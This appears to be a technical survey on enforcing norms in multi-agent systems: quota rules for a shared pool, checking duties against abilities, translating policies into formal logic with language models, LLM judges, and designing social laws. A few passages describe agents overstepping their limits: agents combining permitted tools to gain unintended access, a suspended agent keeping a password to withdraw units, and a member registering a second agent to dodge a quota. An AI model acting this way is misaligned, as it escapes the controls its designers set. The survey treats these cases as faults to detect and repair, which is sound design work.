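| Time | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 1 opens with 100 units | The limit is 10 |
| 2 | A, C, D and E each claim 10 | All four claims are valid and permitted; 60 units remain |
| 3 | B claims 15 | The claim is valid but forbidden; 45 units remain and B owes 5 |
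| 4 | B claims another 5 | The claim is void, because B has already claimed in this round |
| 5 | Round 1 closes | The stock doubles to 90 |
| 6 | Round 2 opens | The limit is 9; B still owes 5 |
| 7 | All five members claim 9 | All the claims are valid and permitted; 45 units remain |
| 8 | B returns 3 | This is less than 5, so the duty continues; the pool holds 48 units |
| 9 | Round 2 closes | B is in breach and cannot claim in round 3 |

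To check whether B is in breach at time 10, the program works backwards. B is in breach if it still owed units when round 2 closed. It came to owe them at time 3, because it had the power to claim and 15 is more than 10. Only a return of at least 5 units could have ended the duty, but the log contains a return of only 3. The duty therefore persisted until time 9. These steps also explain the result, and B or its owner can dispute them, for instance by producing evidence of another return.

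The trace can also show whether the penalty is large enough. After two rounds, B has 21 units and each of its neighbours has 19. The stock doubles from 48 to 96 before round 3, so B loses a permitted share of 9.6 units by missing that round, much more than the 2 it gained.

### Checking that powers, duties and abilities match

Even if every agent obeys the rules, events can leave an agent with a duty it cannot fulfil. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such faults before a system starts running. In its example, loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell.

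The method uses two descriptions of the system. One covers what each party can physically do. The broker can sell only with an instruction from the owner, an active mandate and the goods in hand. Marino and colleagues draw this as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens represent things like the goods and the mandate, and each action uses up or produces tokens. The other description covers the rules:

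- The broker has the power to sell from the start.
- An instruction from the owner gives the broker a duty to sell, which ends with the sale.
- If the owner terminates the arrangement or the broker goes bankrupt, the broker loses the power to sell.
- Bankruptcy gives the broker's creditor the power to seize the goods.

Going through every order in which the events can happen, the check compares the two descriptions at each point. It looks for powers that their holders can never use again, duties that their holders can never fulfil, and abilities that no power covers. The broker example contains all of these:

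| Events, in order | Mismatch | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, sale | The broker still has the power to sell goods that are gone | Change the rules so that a sale ends the power |
| Instruction, bankruptcy | The broker can still sell the goods but has lost the power to do so | Change the system so that bankruptcy cancels the mandate that a sale requires |
| Instruction, bankruptcy, seizure | The broker still has a duty to sell goods that are gone | Change the rules so that bankruptcy ends the duty |

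These mismatches can arise without anyone misbehaving. Marino and colleagues prove that, in their model, rules change only the agents' powers and duties, so the same actions remain physically possible whatever the rules are. Removing an ability therefore requires changing the system itself, whereas changing the rules is enough to remove an obsolete power or duty.

Designers could also make the two descriptions match by giving the bankrupt broker its power back. Marino and colleagues exclude such repairs unless there is an independent reason for them, because otherwise designers could "fix" any security hole by authorising its use. They also require the repaired system to preserve the outcomes its designers want, because a system in which nobody can do anything would pass the check even though no goods would be sold.

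Suppose B keeps a password that lets it withdraw units directly from the pool while it is suspended. No change to the six rules would stop it, so someone has to revoke the password. Marino and colleagues mention the attack on Hugging Face as a recent example of agents that combined tools they were permitted to use for a task and gained access that the designers never intended.

The timing of a penalty can also create a duty that an agent cannot fulfil. If the rules suspended B indefinitely as soon as it took 15 units, and B had used them up, B would owe 5 units with no way to obtain them. The six rules avoid this by letting B harvest once more before its debt is due.

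A duty passes the check if its holder could fulfil it in at least one possible future, however unlikely. The method therefore cannot show that B will have enough units by the deadline. Marino and colleagues repaired their small example by hand and left efficient checking and automatic repair to future work.

### Gaps, vague terms and beliefs

Rules can be consistent and still miss cases. In NetBill, a merchant that sends a forbidden quote pays a fine, plus interest if its balance is too low. Artikis and Sergot point out that a merchant with too little money to pay at all could keep sending forbidden quotes under these two rules. They close the gap by suspending any merchant that has sent one customer 100 unsolicited quotes. The six rules for the pool also have a gap, because B could resign before its debt is due and rejoin later. NetBill prevents this by denying merchants the power to resign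 while they have outstanding obligations.

No list of rules covers every case, so the program needs a default for the rest. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, unless a rule permits them, and permitting ordinary acts unless a rule forbids them. Suppose B offers to sell its share of the next round to D, and no rule mentions such sales. Permitting the sale by default could let D buy up everyone's share before anyone thinks of a limit, while forbidding it would make a harmless exchange wait for a new rule.

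Vague terms are harder to spot, because a rule can look exact until someone has to measure whether an agent obeyed it. In the robot experiment, "stay out of the central cell" could apply to the cube's centre or its whole area, and to its entire path or only where it comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under each reading, the robot obeyed the rule in 65.5 per cent of runs on the strictest and 97.8 per cent on the most lenient. The pool's limit on claims has a similar problem. If D gives B 5 of its own units, a lawyer and a programmer might disagree about whether B has taken 10 units or 15. Anyone who translates a written policy into formal rules has to settle such questions, and should record the answers.

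Precise rules also give wrong results when the facts are wrong. The robot had to judge the cube's position from camera images. It concluded 129 times that it had a duty to move the cube out of the central cell, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else. With exact positions from the simulator, the same rules and planner kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 64.7 per cent with camera images.

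An agent that knows it may be mistaken needs rules that take its uncertainty into account. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm requires the car to move right and let the vehicle pass, with a penalty of 1 point for breaking it. Another forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, with a penalty of 2. The car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right brings a penalty of 2 and staying put brings a penalty of 1. The car should therefore stay where it is, even though moving right would bring no penalty if the road were clear.

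Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best choice by the agent's beliefs is also the best by the facts if the norms depend only on what the agent believes and those beliefs are true. They therefore reword the norms so that the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. In the second case, staying put now breaks no norm, so the car can comply fully using only the information it has, but the emergency vehicle still has to wait, even if the road is clear.

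The rewording also makes the norm harder to enforce in an open society, where a monitor cannot inspect an agent's beliefs. If a rule at the pool required members to take less when they believed there was a drought, B could take its usual share and say it had not known about the drought. That excuse would be harder to make if the rule applied once the log showed that a drought warning had been delivered to B.

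## Turning written policies into formal rules

The pool's six rules are short enough to write by hand, but a university or a hospital starts with long documents in ordinary prose. A person or a language model can translate these documents into formal rules once, and a reasoner then applies the rules to every case. Alternatively, a language model can reread the prose for each case and judge the case directly. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses this second method in a society of agents. When one agent reports another, a model receives the written norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report. It outputs 1 for a clear violation, 0 for no violation and 0.5 if it is unsure.

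### From a policy document to constraints

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, translated five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. The documents run to 81 pages and cover matters such as fees, accommodation and grievances. A small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, does the language work in a pipeline of four stages:

1. A program extracts the text, splits it into 1,663 sentences and records where each one came from.
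2. A filter keeps the 461 sentences with words that typically mark a rule, such as "must" or "may". The model labels each as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or not a rule, which leaves 443 rules.
3. The model rewrites each rule as a logical formula with one main operator: O for obligatory, P for permitted or F for forbidden. If the formula is malformed, the model sees the error and tries once more.
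4. Fixed templates turn each formula into a constraint in SHACL, a standard language for checking records stored as a network of linked facts. An obligation requires at least one matching record, a prohibition allows none, and a permission produces only a note.

If the third stage fails, the model writes the constraint directly from the prose.

The last stage also matches the model's terms to the university's own vocabulary, because a constraint has no data to check if it uses a property that no record contains. At first, only 49.6 per cent of the 351 successful formulas used the right terms. Matching the terms against a fixed list raised this to 86.6 per cent.

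The model's labels were right for 86.9 per cent of the rules, but it was much better at recognising obligations than permissions:

| Type of rule | Number | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 94% |
| Permission | 75 | 65% |
| Prohibition | 60 | 77% |

The model misclassified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. People find "may" difficult too. Kaewsawee and colleagues had to correct 12 of the human labels, mostly for sentences with "may" that stated an obligation. On a separate set of lease contracts, the model recognised almost no permissions. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

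Later in the pipeline, the model produced a well-formed formula for 79.2 per cent of the rules, failing mostly on long or compound sentences. After the direct route had filled the gaps, 42 of the 443 constraints still contained syntax errors. The team's demonstration dashboard skips these, so almost a tenth of the rules go unchecked unless somebody looks for them.

### How much fits into first-order logic

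First-order logic can express general statements about individuals, such as "every student", but not about properties. A rule such as "Two members who share all their properties must receive the same amount" would need higher-order logic, which is harder for machines to reason with. Kaewsawee and colleagues found no rule among the 443 that needed higher-order logic. A program searched all the rules for six kinds of higher-order pattern, and the first author read the 92 for which the model had produced no formula. If these checks missed nothing, the proportion of rules in such documents that need higher-order logic is probably below 0.67 per cent.

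The result comes from a single university, where one person read the policies. It also concerns what first-order logic *could* express, and the pipeline expressed less than that. For example, one policy lets the registrar waive a course prerequisite for documented hardship. The pipeline records that this exception overrides another rule, but relies on a later system, such as a defeasible reasoner, to apply it. Without such a system, a student with a valid waiver could still appear as a violator.

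### One sentence in full

*PolicyKG* illustrates its method with the sentence "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester." The model labels it an obligation and writes:

∀*x* (Student(*x*) → O(payFee(*x*)))

This means that for every *x*, if *x* is a student, *x* ought to pay a fee. The template then produces a constraint that amounts to:

```
applies to:  every Student
requires:    at least 1 payFee record
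otherwise:   report a violation
```

The words "before each semester" have disappeared. The example may have been shortened for print, but the formula and the constraint are both well formed, so a check of their syntax would pass them. A more faithful version is still first-order:

∀*x* ∀*s* (Student(*x*) ∧ Enrolled(*x*, *s*) → O(PaidBefore(*x*, *s*, start(*s*))))

It requires each student to pay the fee for each semester *s* before that semester starts. Suppose that the semesters start on 1 September and 1 February, and that a program checks four students in March:

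| Student | Payments | Short version | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Autumn fee on 20 August, spring fee on 20 January | Complies | Complies |
| Ben | Autumn fee on 20 August, no spring fee | Complies | Violation |
| Chai | Autumn fee on 15 September, spring fee on 20 January | Complies | Violation |
| Dao | None | Violation | Violation |

The faithful version also adds the condition "Enrolled", which exempts students on leave. The policy says "all students" and doesn't specify whether that includes them.

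A wrong label can do as much damage as a missing deadline. Another rule allows students to live off campus from their second semester. If the model mistook that permission for an obligation, every student living in a dormitory from the second semester on would be in violation. At the pool, the opposite mistake is easy to make. "Members may take up to 10 units" sets a limit but is worded like a permission. If a translator labelled it a permission, B could take 15 units without a violation.

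### Catching a bad translation

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, add a rule the text does not support, or misstate a condition. It recommends checking that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. This check would reveal a requirement with no rule, but not the missing deadline, because the tuition sentence has a rule.

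The types of error also vary by subject. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models translate laws and cases into Prolog, a logic programming language, and examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 90 per cent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was misrecording the facts of the case, such as a person's filing status. For airline baggage fees, most errors were numerical.

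A solver can find discrepancies that a reader would miss. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the same requirement several times and uses a solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. Given the two tuition formulas, a solver could return a case like Ben's, and a person could then decide which verdict the policy should give. If the translations keep disagreeing, the prose is probably ambiguous. However, if every translation omits the deadline, they will all agree and the test will not detect the error.

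Automatic tests can give false confidence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier system's five tests caught only 9.2 per cent of the errors its developers planted in correct policies. In the newer system, the language model fills in a fixed template and a compiler builds the policy from it. This guarantees that the policy has the correct form, but not that it matches the meaning of the written original. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, still describes checking the meaning as an open challenge.

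People therefore have to review the result, and they need help to do it well. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a tool that works out exactly which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form. The tool discards any summary that differs too much from the exact answer. On the hardest part of a review task, it raised people's accuracy from 39 to 93 per cent.

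### Letting a model judge

A model that judges cases directly against a written norm doesn't need the norm translated into formal rules, but it has to understand both the norm and the case. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested this understanding on five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories. In two, somebody follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, somebody breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolds the offender and also punishes others for failing to react.

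Five models that accept both text and images answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. They answered once from the text and once from a four-panel comic strip. Two of the authors had agreed on the correct answers.

The models averaged 95.3 per cent on text and 83.6 per cent on images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92 and 76.7 per cent. Across text and images, median accuracy was 95.8 per cent for stories about violations but only 75 per cent for stories in which people were punished for not punishing others. That weakness matters in an agent society whose members must report one another. The norms were familiar and had no exceptions, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how a model would handle a long rule book.

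*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, including tax law and baggage rules. Models could search the rules in a file and run code. With this setup, GPT-5.2 got 60 per cent of difficult tax calculations right, up from 30 per cent with the whole law in its prompt. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 per cent, though runs longer than ten minutes counted as wrong. Much stronger models have appeared since.

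*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether an agent could learn a rule that nobody stated. A newcomer joined a group of agents that discussed exam questions. The others answered "No response" unless its messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Newcomers that relied on a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a Claude Sonnet model. Extra software for inferring norms helped, but the newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. A model that judges by unwritten norms may therefore punish agents for breaking a mere habit.

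### Comparing the two methods

Neither writing Prolog nor answering directly is always more accurate. On hard baggage cases in *DeonticBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 85.8 per cent of the time when it wrote Prolog after seeing worked examples, and 6.2 per cent when it answered directly. On yes-or-no questions about tax law, direct answers scored 70 out of 100, while Prolog with examples scored 28.7. The tax set had only 30 questions, but the gap is large.

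The methods also fail differently. A program that does not run gives no answer, whereas a model asked directly nearly always gives one. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, estimated what this is worth by pricing the errors on 100 tax cases. They counted overpaid tax in full, added a penalty for large underpayments, and charged $270 whenever the system gave no answer and a person had to take over. The results for GPT-5 were:

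| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| Model translates the law and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| People translate the law, model translates the case | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

Translation by the model gave fewer right answers than direct judgement, but it also made fewer mistakes, so its estimated cost was lower. The $299 figure is very uncertain because a few large errors dominate it. The $16 figure leaves out the work of translating the law by hand, which is worthwhile only if many cases share the same rules.

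Translating the policy also takes less computation than having a language model judge every record directly. *PolicyKG* processed all 81 pages in 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Records can then be checked against the finished constraints without a language model, whereas a model that judges directly has to read the policy again for each record.

Direct judgement is also less consistent. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare five confidentiality agreements with 95 company guidelines, making 475 decisions in each of ten runs. On average, 76.1 per cent of the decisions were right in a single run, but only 69.1 per cent were right in all ten, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

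The best argument for using a model's judgement is that it may handle cases the rules did not foresee. Suppose B registers a second agent as a member of the pool and each claims 10 units. Both claims are within the limit, so neither agent breaks the formal rules. A model given the instruction "each participant should take a fair share" might flag this as a violation, but it might also allow it, or decide differently next time. None of these experiments tests such evasions directly, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

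Verdicts from formal rules are easier to explain because, as Jurayj and colleagues note, a program's trace is more reliable than a model's written reasoning. A verdict can still be bad when the trace is faithful. For example, the short tuition rule would clear Ben, and the trace would show exactly why. But anyone who reads the trace can see that the rule ignores the semester, and can correct the rule for every student at once.

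### Dividing the work

Malik and colleagues combine the methods by having a model establish the facts and a solver determine whether a contract complies. In one example, a company objects to contracts that protect spoken information if they allow more than 10 days to confirm it in writing. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether the contract covers spoken information and whether the deadline is 10 days or less. If the contract allows 30 days, the solver reports a violation.

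With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, this design got 93.4 per cent of decisions right in a single run, and 92.1 per cent right in all ten runs. Accuracy alone is a weak measure here, because calling every contract compliant would score 86.5 per cent. Direct judgement scored lower than that because it raised too many false alarms. On the first contract, only half of its warnings were correct, compared with 84 per cent for the mixed design.

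Much of the improvement came from clearer rules. Adding a more precise version of each guideline to the prompt raised the score for direct judgement from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent. The narrow questions and the solver together added the remaining 9 points, but the experiment did not measure their separate effects. A stronger model also narrowed the gap: on a smaller set of 160 decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0 per cent by reading the guidelines directly, against 87.1 per cent for the mixed design with the older Sonnet 4.5. With the newest models, the case for mixed designs is therefore stronger on consistency than on accuracy. All the data came from one company.

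Some policies need more than true-or-false facts. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines a model's answers to narrow questions with ordinary program code, which can count events or repeat a question for each message in a conversation. During development, a strong model invents cases in which the program might depart from the policy, and the developers' software revises the program. Mazza and Levi report that the finished program, which runs on cheap models, matches the accuracy of leading reasoning models and gives far more stable verdicts. It has no formal guarantee, because a language model also supplies the answers treated as correct for the invented cases.

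The facts remain the weak point of any mixed design, so *CPUNeSy* (2026) checks that the source text supports each fact before the logic may use it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee about the logic, with a proved procedure for deciding whether an agent may use a tool, but the guarantee holds only if the formal policy and the inputs are right.

Another option is to run both methods and accept a verdict only when they agree. In the tax experiment, GPT-4.1 got 52 of the 100 cases wrong when it answered directly, and 8 wrong when it translated cases for use with the hand-written law. When Jurayj and colleagues required the two answers to match, 47 cases were right, none were wrong and 53 went to a person. A society could handle that rate of referral for permanent exclusions, but hardly for every claim.

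The pool's log already records each claim as a number, so a logic program can check the quota without a language model. But somebody has to decide whether a message such as "I'll sit this one out" is a promise. A language model could make that one decision and cite the message, and the rules on commitments would then determine what B owes and by when.

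## Choosing rules before the society runs

A formal rule can still be a poor choice. A quota, a rota or a ban on all harvesting would each preserve the shared pool, but under the ban no agent could get any units. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on finding rules that stop agents from obstructing one another while leaving them free to pursue their goals.

### Useful laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a Stanford University project to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and if the robots had to negotiate whenever their paths crossed, they might spend most of their time negotiating. A social law such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without central control or negotiation.

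In their model, a social law lists actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. The designer also lists the states that agents may want to reach, called focal states. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever lawful actions the other agents choose. Each new restriction makes the other agents more predictable, but also removes actions that an agent might need for its own plan.

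### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrate this with robots on an *n* by *n* grid. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Robots receive destinations at random times. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell.

Under the simplest law, every robot follows one fixed loop through every cell. They all keep moving at the same speed, so they never collide and need no sensors. But a robot can't choose its route, so it may have to travel almost the whole loop to reach the cell just behind it. On an *n* by *n* grid, that takes *n*² − 1 steps, or 9,999 when *n* is 100.

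A more flexible law assumes that each robot can detect others one cell away, and that there are few robots relative to the width of the grid. In plain terms, its rules are:

1. A coarse grid of lanes divides the floor into squares. With *m* robots, each square is 2*m* cells wide.
2. Every lane is one-way, and neighbouring parallel lanes run in opposite directions.
3. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the vertical lane has priority.
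4. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the lanes and enters a square.
5. Inside a square, the robot moves along the bottom row and waits for slightly more than 2*n* steps. It then crosses to a fixed exit point in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, by a route that can pass through any cell it needs to visit, and returns to the lanes along a fixed path.
6. Otherwise, a robot may stop only if the one in front of it has stopped.

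The fifth rule prevents collisions within a square by specifying an exact number of steps. If two robots are crossing, the one that set off earlier is always closer to the exit point, so they cannot be in the same cell.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that if a robot alone on the grid could reach its goal in *t* steps, it can do so under this law in *t* + 2*n* + *o*(*n*) steps. The *o*(*n*) term covers delays that become negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. For a goal 100 cells away on the 100 by 100 grid, the main terms add up to 300 steps, though on a grid that small the extra delays could still matter. The robot spends most of the added time waiting inside the square, and it can switch off while it waits, so a long journey takes hardly any extra energy.

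The best law depends on the robots as well as the grid. If robots can restart easily after a stop, the designer can drop the long wait, and journeys take only slightly longer than on an empty grid. If the number of robots grows in proportion to *n*, another law guarantees arrival within 4*n* steps, but gives robots less freedom to combine several errands.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

The designers of the grid could work out these laws by hand. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents and their goals, and proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If a law can allow or forbid each of 40 actions independently, there are about a trillion possible laws.

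The proof turns a logic puzzle into a society. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each of a set of statements so that every clause in a list contains at least one true statement. In the society, each clause becomes a step on an agent's path. The agent can take the step using an action that represents one of the clause's statements, but the action works only if the law forbids the action representing the opposite statement. A law that lets the agent reach the end of the path therefore solves the puzzle.

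The problem remains NP-complete even if only a few transitions are possible from each state. It becomes easy, meaning that the computing time grows only as a polynomial in the number of states, if three further conditions hold:

- There is a fixed, small number of focal states.
- An agent's plan always takes it through the same sequence of states.
- Plans are short.

If any one of these conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. The problem is also easy when an agent's state has separate parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Designers can also tolerate a slow search, because they need to run it only once, before the society starts.

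Rules that take past events into account are harder to find, but some situations need them. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a producer that can serve only one customer at a time while two customers keep placing orders. A fixed rule depends only on the current situation, which never changes here because both customers are always waiting. If the rule forbids serving one of them, that customer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer may serve the same customer every time. A rule that records whose turn it is ensures that both are served.

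Finding such a rule is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Problems of this kind are known to have no polynomial-time solution, whereas for NP-complete problems the question is still open. Given enough time, though, a computer can always determine whether a suitable rule exists. The rule may need an exponential number of settings, and new agents then have to work out which one is in force. Huang and colleagues show that a designer can efficiently check whether every new agent will eventually work this out, however it behaves.

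### Minimal and simple laws

A society may have many useful laws. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) propose two criteria for choosing among them. A law is *minimal* if removing any of its restrictions would make it no longer useful. A law is *simpler* than another if agents have to distinguish fewer situations to obey it.

Their example is a ring of stations with several vehicles, each of which can move forwards, move backwards or stay put. "Always move forwards" is useful, since no vehicles collide and each can reach any station. But it forbids much that would do no harm. A minimal law for the same ring has two restrictions:

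- A vehicle may not stay put if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A vehicle may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free.

If one vehicle is directly behind another, the one in front must move forwards, which makes room for the one behind. Relaxing either restriction would allow collisions unless the law restricted vehicles in some other way.

"Always move forwards" is the simpler law because a vehicle with no sensors can obey it. The minimal law works only if each vehicle can see two stations behind it, and a broken sensor could cause a crash. The minimal law is preferable if the designer expects the vehicles' goals to change, and the simpler one if the designer expects their sensors to fail.

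Neither kind of law is easy to compute. Even deciding whether a single ban can be lifted safely is NP-hard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a fast method for the case where each agent's basic goal is to follow a known plan. It goes through one agent's possible actions and forbids only those that would push the other agent off its plan.

A minimal law can still be bad if the agents' actions sometimes go wrong. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, compare laws by what an agent can count on earning when outcomes are uncertain. They first calculate *E*, the average reward an agent could earn under the law if the others followed a default behaviour, such as doing nothing. They then let every agent follow its own best plan and find the worst combination of those plans. Even then, each agent is sure to earn at least *α*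 × *E* on average, where *α* is the share of *E* that the law guarantees.

A speed limit of 10 miles an hour, for example, makes *α* high but *E* low. Suppose this law lets an agent keep all of a possible 60 points, while a looser one lets it keep 80 per cent of a possible 90. The looser law is better because it guarantees 72 points instead of 60.

In one of their experiments, two agents crossed a narrow grid. A fast move lost 1 point but could end in the wrong cell, a slow move lost 2 points but always ended in the right one, and a collision lost 100. Requiring slow moves helped when the agents travelled in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes. When they had to swap corners by moving clockwise, the requirement helped on short grids but not on long ones, where the penalty for moving slowly outweighed the added safety. Fernandez and colleagues checked laws that people had written, and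 left the automatic search for laws to future work.

### Stable laws

All these results assume that agents obey the rules. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that agents obey a social law only because their designers built them to, and that one agent might do better by breaking the law while the others obey it. The assumption is a serious weakness when different companies build the agents.

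Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore looks for laws that self-interested agents have no reason to break. The agents judge each action by its worst possible payoff. A law is *stable* if, when the other agent obeys it, all lawful actions have the same worst-case payoff and no forbidden action has a better one.

A law that leaves agents some choice can be stable when an exact instruction is not. Suppose that two agents each choose among investments A, B, C and D, and that the law forbids C and D. One agent's payoffs might be:

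| Its choice | If the other chooses A | If the other chooses B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the law told the other agent to choose A, this agent could safely break the law by choosing D and earn 2. When the other agent may choose either A or B, both C and D are risky, so a cautious agent obeys. An agent that cares about its average payoff might still break the law. For example, if the 2s were 3s and the other agent chose A and B equally often, breaking the law would earn 1.5 on average.

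Some games have no stable law, and finding one where it exists is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy when one agent has far fewer options than the other. Later work looked for rules that spread because agents benefit from following them. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) uses evolutionary game theory to search for norms that coordinate the agents and that rational agents are likely to adopt.

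### A quota or a rota for the pool

The designers of the shared pool could give every member a fixed quota of 10 units a round, or let the members take turns, with one taking up to 50 units while the others take nothing. Under either rule, the members take 50 units in total and the remaining 50 double to 100.

| | Fixed quota | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Units per member over five rounds | 50 | 50 |
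| Rounds without a harvest | None | Four out of five |
| What a member must keep track of | Nothing | Whose turn it is |
| Units left per member if each harvest costs 5 units | 25 | 45 |

Whether both laws are useful depends on the members' goals. Both are useful if the members only need an average of 10 units a round. In Rehm's harsher version of the pool, each agent needs 7 units a round to survive, so the last member in the rota would starve before its first turn unless it started with 28 units saved. If each harvest has a fixed cost, such as fuel for a boat, taking turns is much better.

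The two laws permit quite different things, but both are minimal, so minimality cannot be used to choose between them. Under either law, allowing any member one more unit could bring the total to 51 and shrink the pool. The quota is simpler, because it is the same in every round. The rota needs a memory, because the stock is 100 at the start of every round and does not show whose turn it is. If two members both think it is their turn, they can empty the pool in one round.

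Neither law is stable in Tennenholtz's sense if each round counts as a separate game. A member that takes 15 units while the others obey the quota is sure to get 15 instead of 10, unless a penalty takes away the gain. Over several rounds, the result is different. Suppose that one member takes 15 in the first round and everyone takes 10 after that:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
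| Stock at the start | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

In the fifth round, only 4 units are left for each member. The offender ends with 49 units, one less than if it had obeyed, and the pool is empty. It would have gained from the violation only if the society had ended before the fifth round. A fixed quota of 10 therefore has no margin for a single violation, even an accidental one. With a limit of one tenth of the current stock, as in the six rules written earlier, the pool would have stayed at 90.

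### Learning rules from collisions

Designers can compare laws in this way only if they know what the agents can do and what they want. In an open society, both can change when new agents join. Some researchers therefore let a program look for rules while the society is running. In 2013 Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, introduced such a program, called IRON. It watches the agents from outside and repeats four steps:

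1. **Detect a conflict.** The designers specify what counts as one, such as a collision between two cars.
2. **Propose a norm.** IRON looks at what a car involved in the collision could see just before it, and proposes that a car in that situation must stop.
3. **Measure the results.** It records what happens when cars obey the norm and when they break it.
4. **Keep, merge or drop the norm.** IRON merges successful norms into a more general one where it can, and drops those that do badly.

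IRON gives each norm two scores. *Effectiveness* depends on cases where a car obeyed the norm. If *s* of them ended safely and *c* in a collision, the latest score is *s*/(*s* + 5*c*), so a collision counts five times as much as a safe outcome. *Necessity* depends on cases where a car broke the norm, and is 2*c*/(2*c* + *s*), with *s* and *c* counted over those cases. For example, if cars obeyed a norm ten times with one collision, its effectiveness is 9/14, or 0.64. If they broke it ten times with four collisions, its necessity is 8/14, or 0.57. IRON blends each new score with earlier ones, so one chance collision does not outweigh a good record.

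IRON's necessity score relies on cars sometimes disobeying a norm, because the program would have no evidence that the norm was needed if every car always obeyed it.

Morales and colleagues tested IRON on a simulated junction of two roads. Three cars entered at every time step, and each car ignored the norms 30 per cent of the time. A car could see only the cells to its left, in front and to its right, which allowed 216 possible norms and more than 10^65 combinations of them. In all 100 runs, IRON settled on a set of norms that prevents collisions as long as cars obey. In a typical run, it tried 16 norms and ended with four:

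| A car must stop if | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A car on its left is heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cars on its left and in front are both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cars in front and on its right are both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| The car in front is heading the same way as it is | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm has a low necessity score because driving close behind another car seldom causes a collision. IRON kept this norm because it drops only those that score very badly, and without this one cars would occasionally crash.

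Cars took 27.1 time steps on average to cross the junction under these norms, compared with 46.1 under traffic lights and 19 when the junction was empty. The traffic lights were a weak baseline because they let only one of the four lanes move at a time. IRON settled on a stable set of norms in every run when cars broke up to half of the norms that applied to them, but failed when they broke more than 80 per cent.

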